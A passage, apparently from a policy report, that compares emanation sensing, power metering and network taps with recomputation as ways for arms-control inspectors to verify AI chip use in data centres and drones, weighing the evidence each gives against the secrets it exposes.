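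The isolated computers would need stricter protection than the owner's servers. They would handle model weights and users' data on equipment supplied partly by the inspectors, so even a few leaked bits could matter. They would be easier to protect, though, because they might fill only three racks.

### How the methods compare

The table compares the three methods for use on AI chips in data centres.

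| | Emanation sensing | Power metering | Network taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could show | That a chip is active, and perhaps its type of work or the structure of its model | Roughly how much computing took place, and probably whether it was training | Which model produced a given answer, and perhaps how people used it |
| Access needed | A receiver close to the chips, since shielding can block outside listening | Meters on the building, racks or chips | Taps on every monitored connection, isolated computers on site, guards and inspections |
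| Secrets at risk | Model structure and, in principle, weights | The timing, size and type of jobs | Weights, training data and users' conversations, if the isolated computers leak |
| Maturity | Laboratory tests, mostly on single gaming cards and small computers | Meters are standard equipment, but compute accounting needs more research | Ordinary taps are on sale, but the full system is a draft |

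The methods that could provide the best evidence also handle the most sensitive data. Network taps are the clearest example, because they capture the weights and conversations that let inspectors identify a model, which its owner wants to protect. Cankaya's design reduces the risk of a leak by controlling what leaves the isolated computers, whereas a power meter collects less sensitive information.

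Emanation sensing compares poorly with both power metering and repeating a model's calculations. To learn more than a power meter could tell them, inspectors would need a receiver that recorded the radiation in detail, which a host state would have reason to fear. Even then, the recordings would identify a model less reliably than repeating its calculations would. This explains why designers would prefer the other two methods for data centres, although no designer seems to have explicitly compared all three.

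### Drones need a different comparison

These arguments may not apply to drones, because Cankaya and Baker et al. designed their systems for data centres. Compute accounting can reveal a secret training run because large runs need thousands of chips for weeks. A drone can break a rule on the use of force with one small computer and a fraction of a second of processing, so inspectors would learn very little from the total amount of computing.

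Power metering could still be useful in a simpler form. A meter on a drone's controller could compare its readings with a baseline, as an emanation sensor would, and would probably pick up less interference from nearby radio transmitters. But it would have many of the same weaknesses. It would measure the combined activity of everything on the same supply, react to harmless updates and probably miss a change of weights.

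Taps are also harder to use on a drone. Inspectors could attach a device to the cable that carries commands to the weapons and compare what it recorded with the operator's commands after each flight. They could also rerun the approved software on the drone's stored camera images to see whether it would have made the same choices. However, both checks would happen after the drone had used its weapons, and the owner would have to store sensitive mission data. The records would be lost if the drone crashed or was shot down.

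Mittelsteadt suggests a more basic check, in which inspectors look for AI chips inside a weapon and find out which systems they control. A software update can't add a chip, so inspectors could seal the relevant compartments and look for signs of tampering on later visits. This would work best if the forbidden AI needed a specialised chip. It would give little assurance if an ordinary processor could run a small neural network, or if the weapon already had an AI chip for a permitted purpose such as navigation.

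Military AI still lacks a measurement as straightforward as the best nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but their warheads emitted different patterns of neutrons. This measurement was useful because the neutrons came from the thing the treaty restricted. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. An emanation sensor would not fill this gap, because it detects changes in software, not harmful behaviour.
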